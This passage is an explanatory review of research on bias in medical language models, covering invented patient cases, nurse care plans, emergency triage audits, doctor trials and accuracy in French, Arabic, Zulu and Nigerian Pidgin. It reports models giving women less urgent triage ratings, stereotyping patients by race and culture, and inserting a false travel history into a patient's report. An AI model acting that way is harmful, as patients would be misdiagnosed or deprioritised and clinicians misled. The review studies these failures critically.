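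The wording of the request probably matters too. A model that receives 1,000 separate requests for one patient answers each without access to the other 999. If it picks the most typical patient each time, the collection will be badly skewed even though no single case is wrong. Asking for 100 patients at once, in realistic proportions, would test whether the model can reproduce the real rates. Docking and colleagues suggested similar changes to the prompt but did not try them.

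### Care plans and advice

A care plan is closer to a decision than an invented case is, because a nurse might follow it. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases* (2025), Bai, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 write plans for a heart patient who insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. They described the patient in 96 ways, combining sex, age, income, education and urban or rural residence, and generated 100 plans for each description. Two researchers recorded which of eight themes each of the 9,600 plans contained.

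Nearly every plan included communication and emotional support, but other themes varied. Plans for elderly patients were 1.62 times as likely to include family support and 1.33 times as likely to include pain management. Plans for rural patients were 1.23 times as likely as those for urban patients to involve the family. Low-income patients were 10% less likely than high-income patients to get advice about changing their surroundings, such as making the room calmer. With 100 plans per description, these differences are unlikely to be noise, but all the plans were for the same incident.

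It's hard to tell which patients got better care. More family support might help an elderly patient, or it might reflect an assumption that they can't cope alone. Two experienced nurses rated 500 of the plans on a five-point scale, and their ratings don't consistently favor privileged patients:

- Plans for low-income patients scored 0.33 points higher for completeness than plans for middle-income patients.
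- Plans for urban patients scored 0.22 points higher for completeness than plans for rural patients, but 0.09 lower for safety.
- Plans for men scored 0.34 points higher for safety than plans for women.

Bai and colleagues conclude that socially advantaged patients got less safe plans. This conclusion rests mainly on a barely significant 0.09-point difference for urban patients, while men's plans scored higher on safety than women's by a much larger margin. The gap between men and women deserves a follow-up with more scenarios. The study did not test race.

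Wang and colleagues asked seven chatbots 78 questions about childhood obesity, three times each, and examined the tone and content of the advice. Six of the questions described a child without giving any demographic details, and none of the 126 answers to these contained stigmatizing language. However, these answers reveal little about whether the models stereotype particular groups, because the questions didn't mention any. The answers rarely discussed social causes such as food prices or unsafe neighborhoods. Qwen did so most often, in 39% of its answers.

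The other questions described two ten-year-olds, specified that all other conditions were equal, and asked which child was more likely to become obese. When both children had the same risk factor, such as poor sleep, the models chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 majority decisions. Six of the seven models chose the Black child over the White child in most of the areas tested. The seventh, ChatGPT, always rated the two as equally at risk.

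These answers match US statistics, in which obesity is more common among poorer children and among Black and Hispanic children. Whether they are biased depends on what "all other conditions are equal" means. If both children have the same diet, sleep, activity and neighborhood, most of the reasons for the difference in obesity rates no longer apply, and race should matter much less. A parent could easily take these answers to mean that a Black child is naturally prone to obesity.

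Wang and colleagues found poor consistency between repeated answers to the six neutral questions, but they don't report how often the three runs of each comparison agreed. Taking the majority of three runs removes only some of the noise. The remaining noise probably matters little for income, where the answers were almost unanimous, but more for urban and rural children, where the models disagreed. Qwen, a Chinese model, chose the rural child in all six areas, although Wang and colleagues write in their summary that the Chinese models rated urban children at higher risk.

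### When stereotyped writing does harm

To write a case, the model starts with a disease and generates a patient who has it. When diagnosing a patient, it can use symptoms and test results, which may outweigh any association between race and disease.

Suppose 14% of a population and 40% of the people with a certain disease are Black. The disease is then about four times as common in Black people as in everyone else. A model that makes 97% of its invented patients with the disease Black writes as if it were about 200 times as common. If the model diagnosed patients on that basis, it would almost never suggest the disease for a White patient. Such a large effect should be easy to see in diagnostic tests, but one study of GPT-4 found no significant difference in accuracy between racial groups, according to the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large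 language models*. The review also reports that Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 recommended advanced scans less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups.

The best way to look for a connection between the invented cases and the diagnoses is to test both tasks on the same diseases. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* nearly does this. GPT-4 made 90% of its invented heart failure patients male, although about half of real patients are. It overrepresented men in 93% of the 15 conditions, and GPT-4o did so in 73%. The researchers also ran a diagnostic test in which they changed only the patient's gender and, as the title indicates, concluded that the models disadvantage women in diagnosis too. To link the two problems, they would need to show that diagnoses shift most for the diseases whose invented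 patients are most skewed. Docking and colleagues likewise say that the effect of biased writing on clinical decisions still needs direct testing.

Some uses do harm without any such link, because people use the generated text itself. If a medical school uses a model to write its teaching cases, students may see sarcoidosis almost only in Black women and fail to consider it in a White man. A teacher who reads one case at a time won't notice, since each is plausible. Choosing the patients' race and sex before asking for the cases would avoid this particular problem.

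The same applies to synthetic patient records, which researchers use when privacy rules keep them from sharing real ones. In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, seven models wrote records for 20 diseases, and all produced skewed racial distributions. The larger models often made nearly all the patients with a disease the same gender. A diagnostic tool trained on those records would see few examples of patients from the underrepresented groups.

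Invented details are more dangerous in a real patient's report. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* had GPT-3.5 write reports on 200 patients and found bias in how 16 of them restated the patient's information. Some reports falsely stated that Black men had taken a safari trip to South Africa. A doctor who believed this might order tests for tropical infections and take longer to find the real illness.

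## Hospital records and trials with doctors

Invented cases can't show how often a biased decision would come up in a hospital, because nobody knows how closely the cases resemble its real patients. Hospital records contain the real mix of complaints and urgency. They often also show what happened next, such as admission, intensive care or death. These outcomes can help settle which of two different answers was right.

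Records also contain past human decisions. The triage level in a chart is a nurse's quick judgment. Young and Matthews cite research on matched cases in which Black patients got less urgent ratings than White patients and waited longer. If a nurse underrated a woman's chest pain, a model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. Even the list of symptoms depends on what the staff asked about and wrote down.

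It's hard to tell how accurate the nurses' ratings are. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Joseph Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o the practice cases in the official triage handbook, and it chose the correct level in 79% of them. On real records from a Boston hospital, it matched the nurse's level in only 57%. Some of the drop must come from the model's mistakes and some from the nurses', but the ratings alone don't show how much comes from each.

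The Boston records come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of about 425,000 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2011 and 2019. Most triage audits based on records use it at least in part, so similar results across these audits may reflect one hospital's patients and note-taking habits.

### Swapping the sex of Boston patients

Young and Matthews built the EQUITRIAGE cases from this database. They balanced the sample across urgency levels and eight kinds of complaint instead of keeping the real case mix. About 17% of their cases were at level 1, the most urgent, compared with 6% of the hospital's visits. This gave them enough rare emergencies to study, but the overall rates don't apply directly to a real waiting room.

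Five models rated 9,346 pairs at temperature 0 with an ordinary prompt. The table shows the number of pairs per 1,000 in which each patient got the less urgent rating, calculated from the published flip rates and ratios.

| Model | Pairs that changed | Woman less urgent, per 1,000 | Man less urgent, per 1,000 | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 82 | 38 | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) |
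| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 67 | 50 | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 52 | 47 | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 61 | 66 | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 210 | 228 | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) |

Nemotron, made by Nvidia, changed its answer in nearly half the pairs but hardly favored either sex, so its changes may be mostly random variation between runs. Young and Matthews measured this variation only on Gemini, which changed 2 of 499 answers when given the same prompts again. The rate for the other four models is unknown, but random variation wouldn't produce DeepSeek's two-to-one split.

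DeepSeek's split was most lopsided for chest pain, where the woman got the less urgent rating in 91 pairs and the man in 10. If the eight complaints had roughly equal numbers of pairs, the woman got the less urgent rating in about 8% of chest pain pairs, no more often than in the whole sample. The man got it in fewer than 1%, compared with about 4% overall. Chest pain therefore stands out because the model almost never gave the man the less urgent rating. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was also high, at 4.8 to 1. Young and Matthews had expected a large gap for psychiatric complaints too, but DeepSeek's ratio there was only 1.45 to 1.

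These counts don't prove that the woman's rating was the wrong one. The models rated many patients of both sexes as less urgent than the nurses did. Gemini put only 1.6% of cases at level 1 and rated 78% of the nurses' level 1 patients as level 2. For someone who needs resuscitation, this underrating could matter more than the difference between the sexes.

### Which women lose out

Like Gemini, GPT-4.1 Nano showed a higher ratio for older women, rising from 0.80 for patients under 45 to 1.68 for those 65 and over. DeepSeek's ratio peaks at 2.90 in middle age and falls to 1.97 in the oldest group, though Young and Matthews count it as part of the same trend. Mistral and Nemotron show no clear pattern.

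An invented case produced the opposite pattern. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to three models, 30 times for each combination of age and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room for young men in 97% of runs and for young women in 7%. The figures were 67% and 7% for GPT-5.4 mini, and 23% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At age 65, the gap disappeared for all three models.

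The models tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure inside the skull that has no apparent cause and is most common in women of childbearing age. For men, they kept a tumor or other mass among the possible diagnoses. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension may well be more likely in the young women, but triage has to allow for a tumor or other mass because it would be dangerous to miss.

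One case can't show how models treat headaches in general, but it suggests why the age pattern varies. A woman may be disadvantaged at whatever age the model associates her symptoms with a less urgent condition. That could be when she is young for this headache, and when she is old for chest pain. Repeating the test with other complaints and recording the diagnosis each time would check this.

### Separating the name from the gender

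The main EQUITRIAGE test changed the patient's sex and first name together. Young and Matthews also tested each change separately. In the gender test, a woman named Keisha became a man named Keisha. In the name test, she stayed a woman but her name changed to Aaliyah, which is also common among Black women.

| Change | DeepSeek: pairs changed | DeepSeek: ratio | Gemini: pairs changed | Gemini: ratio |
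|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

For DeepSeek, changing only the gender word produced a net shift against women of about 24 per 1,000 pairs, compared with 44 when the name changed too. So the word accounts for a little over half of the bias, and a matching name seems to strengthen it. As a control, replacing one Black woman's name with another changed almost as many answers as changing the patient's sex did, but in no particular direction. Most of DeepSeek's 12% therefore seems to be sensitivity to small edits or instability, and the bias shows up only in the direction of the changes.

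Oddly, changing one detail altered more of Gemini's answers than changing both. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name steadies the model and that the bias arises only from the combination. However, they ran the altered cases for these extra tests through a different hosting service from the one that had rated the originals. Removing both name and gender while keeping the age also changed 18% of ratings. Since three such different edits each changed 18% to 19% of answers, the change of service is an obvious possible cause. Until someone reruns the originals on the same service, we can't use the Gemini figures to separate the effect of the name from that of the gender.

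### Calibrated by sex, unequal in pairs

DeepSeek's bias against women hardly shows in its calibration. Among the patients it rated level 2, the hospital had admitted 58% of the women and 57% of the men. Among those it rated level 3, the hospital had admitted 43% of both.

Suppose a model puts 400 of 1,000 women at level 2, where 58% need admission, and another 400 at level 3, where 43% do. It then moves 44 women from level 2 down to level 3, which is DeepSeek's net shift per 1,000 pairs. If half of the 44 need admission, the admission rate rises from 58% to 59% at level 2 and from 43% to 43.7% at level 3. Both changes are far below the three-point limit Young and Matthews set, yet 22 women who need admission now have a less urgent rating.

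### A model trained to triage like the nurses

DeepSeek could have learned its bias from any part of its training text. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate nurses in order to measure the bias in the nurses' own decisions.

Researchers further trained Mistral NeMo 12B, an open-weight model, on records from Bordeaux University Hospital in France. The model learned to use the notes, vital signs and other details of each visit to predict the urgency level the nurse had chosen. On 72,444 records kept out of training, its agreement with the nurses was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Published figures for agreement between human experts range from 0.61 to 0.81.

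A second model then rewrote each record with the patient's sex swapped. An emergency doctor and a doctoral researcher checked 750 of the rewritten notes and found no changed or invented clinical facts, though a few notes may have kept a stray gendered word.

The predicted level changed in 8.4% of the Bordeaux pairs. Overall, the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get the less urgent rating (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3). The researchers repeated the exercise on Boston records, where 28% of pairs changed and the net difference was 2.2 points (1.7 to 2.7). Young and Matthews cite 2.1% for Bordeaux, about twice the current figure of 1.1 points.

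Because the researchers trained the model only to predict the nurses' choices, these figures estimate how differently the nurses would have rated the same written record for a woman and a man. They don't measure the bias of an off-the-shelf chatbot. The model could still have brought some bias from its original training, but two checks suggest that this isn't the main source:

- **The nurse's sex.** The Bordeaux records say whether the nurse was a man or a woman. The model's bias appeared almost entirely in visits handled by female nurses, who saw most of the patients. A bias left over from general internet text would have little reason to follow the nurse's sex.
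- **A model without general training.** The researchers also built a smaller model from the Bordeaux records alone. One measure of its bias was about the same as the main model's, and another was lower, at 0.4 points instead of 1.0.

Like any label swap, the test misses bias in how the nurses worded the record.

Another result suggests the nurses' bias was slight. When the researchers removed all signs of sex from the Boston records and retrained the model, the average gap between its ratings of women and men disappeared, and its agreement with the nurses went from 0.60 to 0.63. If the nurses had relied heavily on the patient's sex, a model without that information should have predicted their decisions less well.

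Young and Matthews compare ratios with a difference in percentage points when they describe the bias in their five models as substantially larger than the Bordeaux figure. In percentage points, the net shift against women is 4.4 for DeepSeek, 1.7 for Gemini and 0.5 for GPT-4.1 Nano, while the other two models lean slightly against men. Only DeepSeek is clearly more biased than the model that copied the Boston nurses, and that comparison is rough because the two samples had different mixes of patients.

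Guerra-Adames and colleagues calculate that a difference as small as 1.1 points would mean about 110,000 extra less-urgent ratings for women each year across France. They add that this number should be given little practical weight, since nobody has shown that the difference affects patient care or harms anyone.

### Race and sex together

Tests that compare only men and women can miss a bias that affects only Hispanic women, for example. In EQUITRIAGE, DeepSeek's ratio was 2.79 among Hispanic patients and 1.92 among Black patients. But if Hispanic patients made up about 8% of the pairs, matching their share of the hospital's visits, the higher ratio is based on only about 100 changed answers, which is too few to show that the two groups differ.

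Lee and colleagues took a small public sample of the Boston records and wrote twelve versions of each patient, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. 190 patients remained after they dropped those with mostly missing data. Seven models rated every version.

Race made a significant difference in five of the models and sex in three (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet). Those three rated the women as more urgent than the men, the reverse of DeepSeek's pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini showed no significant difference by race, sex or the two combined. GPT-4o mini had the largest gap, giving Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05, about two-thirds of a level less urgent.

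That gap may be overstated. GPT-4o mini's averages are all multiples of 1/65, which suggests that they cover 65 patients instead of 190. The averages for GPT-4o and the two Claude models fit even smaller samples, of 42 to 60 patients, while those for the other three models fit 190. The four smaller samples may include only patients whose rating varied between versions. In that case, GPT-4o mini's gap across all 190 patients would be about a quarter of a level.

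Lee and colleagues write that White men were consistently the least favored group in all the models. Their own averages show this in only three of the seven models, and in one of those three White men tied with Asian men. Still, none of the significant results fits the familiar human pattern of worse care for Black patients and women. Lee and colleagues suspect, as Young and Matthews do in their pain audit, that safety training has overcorrected the models.

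SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes a later experiment with similar results. Xiaoyang Wang and colleagues assembled twenty teams of models, using five open-weight models and four ways for the members to communicate, and gave them cases based on 120 Boston visits. In 57 of 60 runs, the teams rated the Black versions of the patients as more urgent, and the other three runs showed no difference.

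The direction of the shift is remarkably consistent, but all 60 runs used the same patients, and the number of runs doesn't measure the size of the shift. The example in SmarterArticles compares "a 47-year-old Black male" with "a 47-year-old male", so part of the effect could come from adding any racial label, as it did in the triage of children.

### Checking against what happened to the patient

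Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas used patient outcomes to identify when a changed decision was wrong. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how they used records from Stanford and the Boston hospital to pair patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They asked three open-weight models which patient in each pair should come first. Given only neutral clinical facts, all three did much better than chance at choosing the patient who later deteriorated.

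The researchers then added a detail to that patient's summary and checked whether the model switched to the other patient. Such a switch is harmful by the study's standard, because it puts the sicker person second. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports results from 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. These were the highest rates, and the results varied a lot between models.

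Young and Matthews note that mentioning age, homelessness or substance use also harmed the models' performance. These results are more convincing because mentioning race, language or insurance did not consistently cause harm. If any extra sentence could distract the models, adding the patient's race should have done similar damage.

Stigmatizing phrases did more harm than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some also changed the facts, and therefore the patient's medical risks. For example, the neutral phrase "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" was paired with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". If anything, the added facts should have made the patient more urgent, since injecting drugs can cause dangerous infections.

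Outcomes are an imperfect standard too. If a nurse spotted a very sick patient early and prompt treatment prevented a collapse, the record shows only that the patient didn't deteriorate. Choosing between two patients is also simpler than ranking everyone in a full waiting room. Still, this is the best evidence that details about a patient's life can lead a model to the wrong decision, and it points to psychiatric history and frequent visits more than to race.

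The result for race also seems to conflict with the findings of Lee and colleagues, but the models and the question were different. A shift of a fraction of a level toward Black patients might rarely reverse a choice between two people. If it did reverse one when the Black patient was sicker, that switch would correct a mistake, so a count of harmful switches would exclude it.

### When doctors see the advice

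All of these tests examine only the model's answer. In a hospital, a doctor or nurse reads the answer and might correct, ignore or follow a biased suggestion.

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial of AI assistance*, Goh and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US doctors a video of a patient with chest pain. Each doctor was randomly assigned to see either a White man or a Black woman, with the same medical details. The doctors answered questions about urgency, risk and treatment, then saw advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers.

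After the doctors saw the advice, the share of their answers that matched medical guidelines rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. The doctors were willing to change their minds, but their answers improved about equally for both patients, so the original gap in favor of the Black woman barely changed.

This is mildly encouraging, but the trial was small. With one case and about 25 doctors per video, it could easily have missed a moderate difference in how much the advice helped each patient. The trial randomized which patient the doctors saw, but every doctor received GPT-4's suggestions, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second chance to answer. Most importantly, the advice was good enough to help both patients, so the trial can't show what doctors do when a model gives worse advice about a woman than about a man, which is the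 concern raised by the record studies.

Larger trials that vary both the patient and the quality of a language model's advice are hard to find. The closest evidence from routine care concerns AI triage tools in general. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study in which nurses used such a tool in a working emergency department. They identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. Both results are averages over all patients, which can improve even if care gets worse for one group.

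Projections of the benefits have the same limitation. Ashour and El-Banna estimate that AI-assisted triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. A hospital would also need to know which patients' critical illnesses the tool still misses. For digital and telephone triage, *AI Triage in Primary Care* cites signs of worse outcomes among low-income, ethnic minority and displaced patients, but calls the numerical data sparse.

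Almost nothing is known about bias in the care patients receive when staff use a language model. The paired tests can't measure this bias, because it depends on which suggestions the staff correct. Suppose a model, like DeepSeek, gives the less urgent rating to the woman in 82 of 1,000 pairs and to the man in 38. If nurses correct half of these low ratings for each sex, the net gap shrinks from 44 pairs to 22. If they correct only 40% of the women's and 60% of the men's, it shrinks only to 34. The gap could grow if nurses who underrate women's urgency override the model when it rates a woman as urgent.

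Measuring this would take a large trial. Suppose about 40% of patients normally get one of the two most urgent levels, as at the Boston hospital, and a tool widens the gap in that share between women and men by two percentage points. A trial that randomly assigned visits to triage with or without the tool would need about 75,000 visits to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At the rate recorded in the Boston database, one hospital would have that many visits in about a year and a half.

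## Cultural cues, other languages and local medicine

Most of the tests so far, apart from the study of Bordeaux triage records, used English cases and assumed that the right answer was the same wherever the patient lived. To test a model on the case of a man in the French city of Lille who suddenly can't move his right arm, a researcher could write the case in English and add that he is Muslim, translate it into French, or ask which brain scan he should have first. Neither his religion nor the language should affect the diagnosis, but the choice of scan depends on the country, because French hospitals put more weight on early MRI and American ones on a quick CT. Studies of cultural bias may test any of these three things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

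### Cultural cues in English cases

Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026), in *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, took 150 medical licensing questions and had a language model add details linking the patient to one of three groups: Indigenous Canadians, Middle Eastern Muslims or Southeast Asians. Some details were identifiers that named the group, such as "a 31-year-old Muslim man from a Middle Eastern city". Others were background details that only suggested it, for example by saying that the symptoms began during evening prayer at a mosque. For each group, every question got one version with the identifier, one with the background detail and one with both. A clinician checked that the right answer never changed. As a control, the researchers added a sentence saying that the patient had arrived with a family member and shown ID at registration.

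Five models answered each of the 1,650 questions with a single letter. The table gives their accuracy on the control questions and how much it changed with each cue, in percentage points, averaged over the three groups.

| Model | Control | Identifier | Background detail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.0% | −0.2 | −0.4 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | −0.2 | 0.0 | −4.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 72.7% | −3.1 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
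| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | −0.7 | +0.7 | −2.7 |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.7% | −0.7 | +0.7 | −2.7 |

In four of the five models, neither cue alone changed accuracy by more than about one question (0.7 points). Together, the cues lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points in all 15 combinations of model and group, a consistency that random variation between reruns is unlikely to produce.

However, the combined version also adds more text than the control, with insertions in two places instead of one extra sentence. Yang and colleagues found that rewording alone can change answers, so some of the loss may come from the extra editing. A fairer control would add a neutral detail in each of the same two places.

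The reported significance can't be right either. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri give a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴ for every model and every kind of cue. They used Cochran's Q, which tests whether the share of correct answers differs between versions of the same questions. GPT-5.2 got 139 of the 150 original questions right, and 135, 135 and 137 in the three versions with identifiers. The lowest p-value these counts could produce is about 0.02. The study's confidence intervals are a better guide and show a clear drop in accuracy with both cues mainly for DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma 4B.

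Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri conclude that models are more sensitive to identifiers than to background details, but only MedGemma 27B's accuracy figures fit that conclusion at all well. Their main evidence comes from a second round, in which the models explained each answer in two or three sentences and GPT-5.2 flagged the explanations that drew on the patient's culture. For MedGemma 4B, 42 flagged explanations ended in a wrong answer when the question had an identifier, compared with 15 when it had a background detail. The counts were 47 and 25 for MedGemma 27B, and 42 and 27 for Llama. For GPT-5.2, the count was slightly lower with identifiers, at 18 compared with 21.

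In the flagged explanations, the researchers found unsupported claims that a disease was common in the patient's group, and guesses about the patient's diet. Identifiers could plausibly do more harm because naming the group prompts this kind of reasoning more directly than mentioning a mosque does. But a model summarizing a case is also more likely to repeat the words "Muslim man" than the place where the symptoms began, so identifiers would produce more flagged explanations even if they did no harm.

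For DeepSeek-R1, the study attributes 193 wrong answers to explanations that drew on an identifier, but its accuracy figures imply that the model got only about 28 of those 441 questions wrong. Unless the 193 includes extra runs, one of the two figures is mistaken.

For every model, more than half of the flagged explanations ended in a wrong answer, whereas GPT-5.2 was right about 91% of the time overall. But a model may fall back on the patient's background when it can't solve a question, in which case the question's difficulty caused both the cultural reasoning and the error.

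Explaining the answer seems to have helped some models. GPT-5.2's loss with both cues shrank from 4.2 points to 2.7, while DeepSeek-R1 still lost 6.6. In these runs, identifiers changed 22% to 28% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, and the control sentence changed none. That last result needs checking, because the same sentence had lowered Llama's accuracy by 4 points when the model answered with a letter alone. If it held up, the contrast would be strong evidence of cultural bias.

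### The same case in another language

In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) compared English and French prompts on 180 short cases from 16 specialties. Two physicians wrote the cases in French and translated them into English, so any clumsy translation should have lowered the English scores. They then marked every answer out of 18, with 15 points for the reasoning and 3 for the final diagnosis.

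Four of the five models did better in English. The average advantage was 0.91 points for Llama 3.1 405B, 0.78 for BioMistral 7B, 0.49 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.37 for DeepSeek-R1. For OpenAI's o3 it was 0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.27. Llama's gap was the largest, but it was only 5% of the scale. Llama was also the only model whose final diagnoses were significantly worse in French. Most of the difference was in the reasoning. For example, three models mentioned the other diagnoses a doctor should consider less often in French.

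The result for o3 is encouraging but partly due to the scale, because a median score of 18 out of 18 in both languages leaves little room for a difference to show. The two physicians also agreed poorly on o3's answers (about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement). The final diagnosis is easier to judge, and o3 got full marks for it about 86% of the time in either language.

The physicians could also see which language they were marking. If French was their first language, they may have noticed awkward French more readily than awkward English.

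French is an easy test because models are trained on a great deal of French text. *HealMed* (2026) covers nine languages, with the same 1,000 items in each, and two medical experts checked every translation. Fourteen models answered 600 of the items, which were exam questions and questions about whether one medical statement follows from another. Average scores were lower than in English by 2 to 4 percentage points in German, Spanish and Portuguese, about 6 in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15 in Swahili and 29 in Zulu.

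Those averages hide a wide split between models. The table gives average accuracy across the six sets of questions, calculated from the published results.

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 85% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| o4-mini | 87% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% | 82% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 61% | 50% |
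| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 59% | 48% |
| MedGemma 27B | 77% | 61% | 41% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 82% | 66% | 30% |

The first five models are commercial. *HealMed* reports a language gap of 1.9 to 5.5 points for them, but it averages Thai with the two African languages and compares that average with six better-resourced languages. The commercial models scored 6 to 13 points lower in Zulu than in English.

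The other four are open-weight models, which a clinic can run on its own computers without sending patient data abroad or relying on a good internet connection. These are strong reasons for a rural South African clinic to choose one, but the model would also perform worst there.

Medical training doesn't close the gap. MedGemma 27B, which is Gemma 3 27B with further medical training, scores 6 points higher than the original in English but 9 points lower in Zulu.

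Without reasoning, Qwen3 32B got 1% of one set of Zulu exam questions right, far below what guessing would achieve, probably because it failed to give a usable letter. The instructions were in Zulu too, so the score depends on the ability to follow them as well as on medical knowledge. A missing answer is less dangerous than a confident wrong one, because a doctor would notice that it was missing.

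When the models wrote full answers instead, GPT-5.4 did as well in Thai, Swahili and Zulu as in the other languages. Across the ten models tested this way, however, 60% of the Zulu answers scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 10% of the English ones, and 64% of the Zulu answers contained wrong or misleading medical terms. Another language model gave these scores. It agreed well with medical experts in Thai (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all in Japanese (0.11), and the researchers did not check this in Swahili or Zulu.

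### Is it the language or the translation?

A low score in Zulu could mean that the model is weak in Zulu or that the translation is bad. *HealMed* tried to separate the two by testing the models on both the original machine translations and expert-corrected versions. The average absolute change in accuracy was 5.8 points in Zulu and 4.9 in Thai. The researchers conclude that translation quality materially affects the results.

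For Zulu, that is hard to reconcile with the experts' corrections, which changed only about 1% of the words. Noise inflates averages of absolute shifts like these. Each model answered each question once at a temperature of 0.7, and each exam set had only 75 questions. If a model changed a fifth of its answers on a rerun, which is plausible in a language it handles badly, noise alone would move its score on one set by about 4 points. Running the same translation twice would show how much of the shift comes from the corrections.

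In *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks*, Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested six models on exam questions written in Arabic and on English versions made with Google Translate. Because the questions were originally in Arabic, any translation errors should lower the English scores. All six models nevertheless did better in English, by between 0.5 points (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 19.6 points (Med42 70B, a medical model).

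Abouzahir and colleagues looked for the cause in how models split words into pieces called tokens. Most of these models use about 2.4 tokens for an Arabic word and 1.6 for an English one. More tokens make a long question harder to process, and accuracy did fall on the longer Arabic questions. But DeepSeek-V3.2 splits Arabic words as finely as Med42 and has almost no gap between the two languages, so splitting can't be the main cause.

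Compression may have widened some of the gaps. The researchers had to compress three of the models to fit them on their machines, and those three had the largest gaps (8.3, 15.5 and 19.6 points). Compression could plausibly do more damage to a model's performance in a language it handles less well. Running one of the three uncompressed would test this.

In the strongest recent models, the gap has nearly closed for widely used languages, but *HealMed* found a gap for Zulu in every model it tested. Most open-weight and medical models still have substantial gaps in languages with far more written material than Zulu. English isn't always ahead. In *Cross-Linguistic Failures and Disparities in LLM Medical Reasoning*, which tested GPT-4o and several Claude and Gemini models, the best language depended on the question set.

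### Everyday speech

All of these tests use the standard written form of a language, which is often not what a patient speaks. The Arabic questions are in Modern Standard Arabic, not the dialects people speak at home. In Nigeria, a patient might describe their symptoms in Nigerian Pidgin, which about 120 million people speak.

In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) wrote 20 cases in standard English, Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English. Two models had to choose between COVID-19, another pneumonia and no disease. Llama 3.1 8B got 80% right in standard English, 65% in Pidgin and 60% in Yoruba-inflected English. N-ATLAS, a model built for Nigerian languages, got 85%, 55% and 75%, respectively.

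Llama diagnosed three fewer of the 20 patients correctly in Pidgin. Those were the only diagnoses it changed, and three changes would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time. N-ATLAS diagnosed six fewer correctly, which is more suggestive of a real drop, with a p-value between 0.03 and 0.11 depending on which answers changed. Eleven of the 20 patients had COVID-19, so a program that always answered "COVID-19" would have matched its 55% accuracy.

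Surprisingly, the Nigerian model, N-ATLAS, did worse in Pidgin than a general model. Gabriel and Yusuf suspect that it learned the formal Pidgin of news broadcasts rather than the kind people speak in clinics. That's a reasonable guess, and they could test it by writing the same cases in both kinds of Pidgin. For now, the audit is a good reason to run a larger one.

### Whose guidelines a model follows

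A model could be equally accurate in every language and still give a doctor in Lille the standard American advice. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, tested for this with 30 invented cases. In each, an American medical society disagreed with a French, British, Canadian or pan-European one about which scan to do, when to do it, or whether to scan at all.

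The researchers first asked the question without mentioning a country or a guideline. OpenAI's o3, France's Mistral Large and China's DeepSeek-R1 each followed the American guideline in 27 of the 30 cases. When the researchers asked in French, the models still followed it in 26, 24 and 25 cases, respectively.

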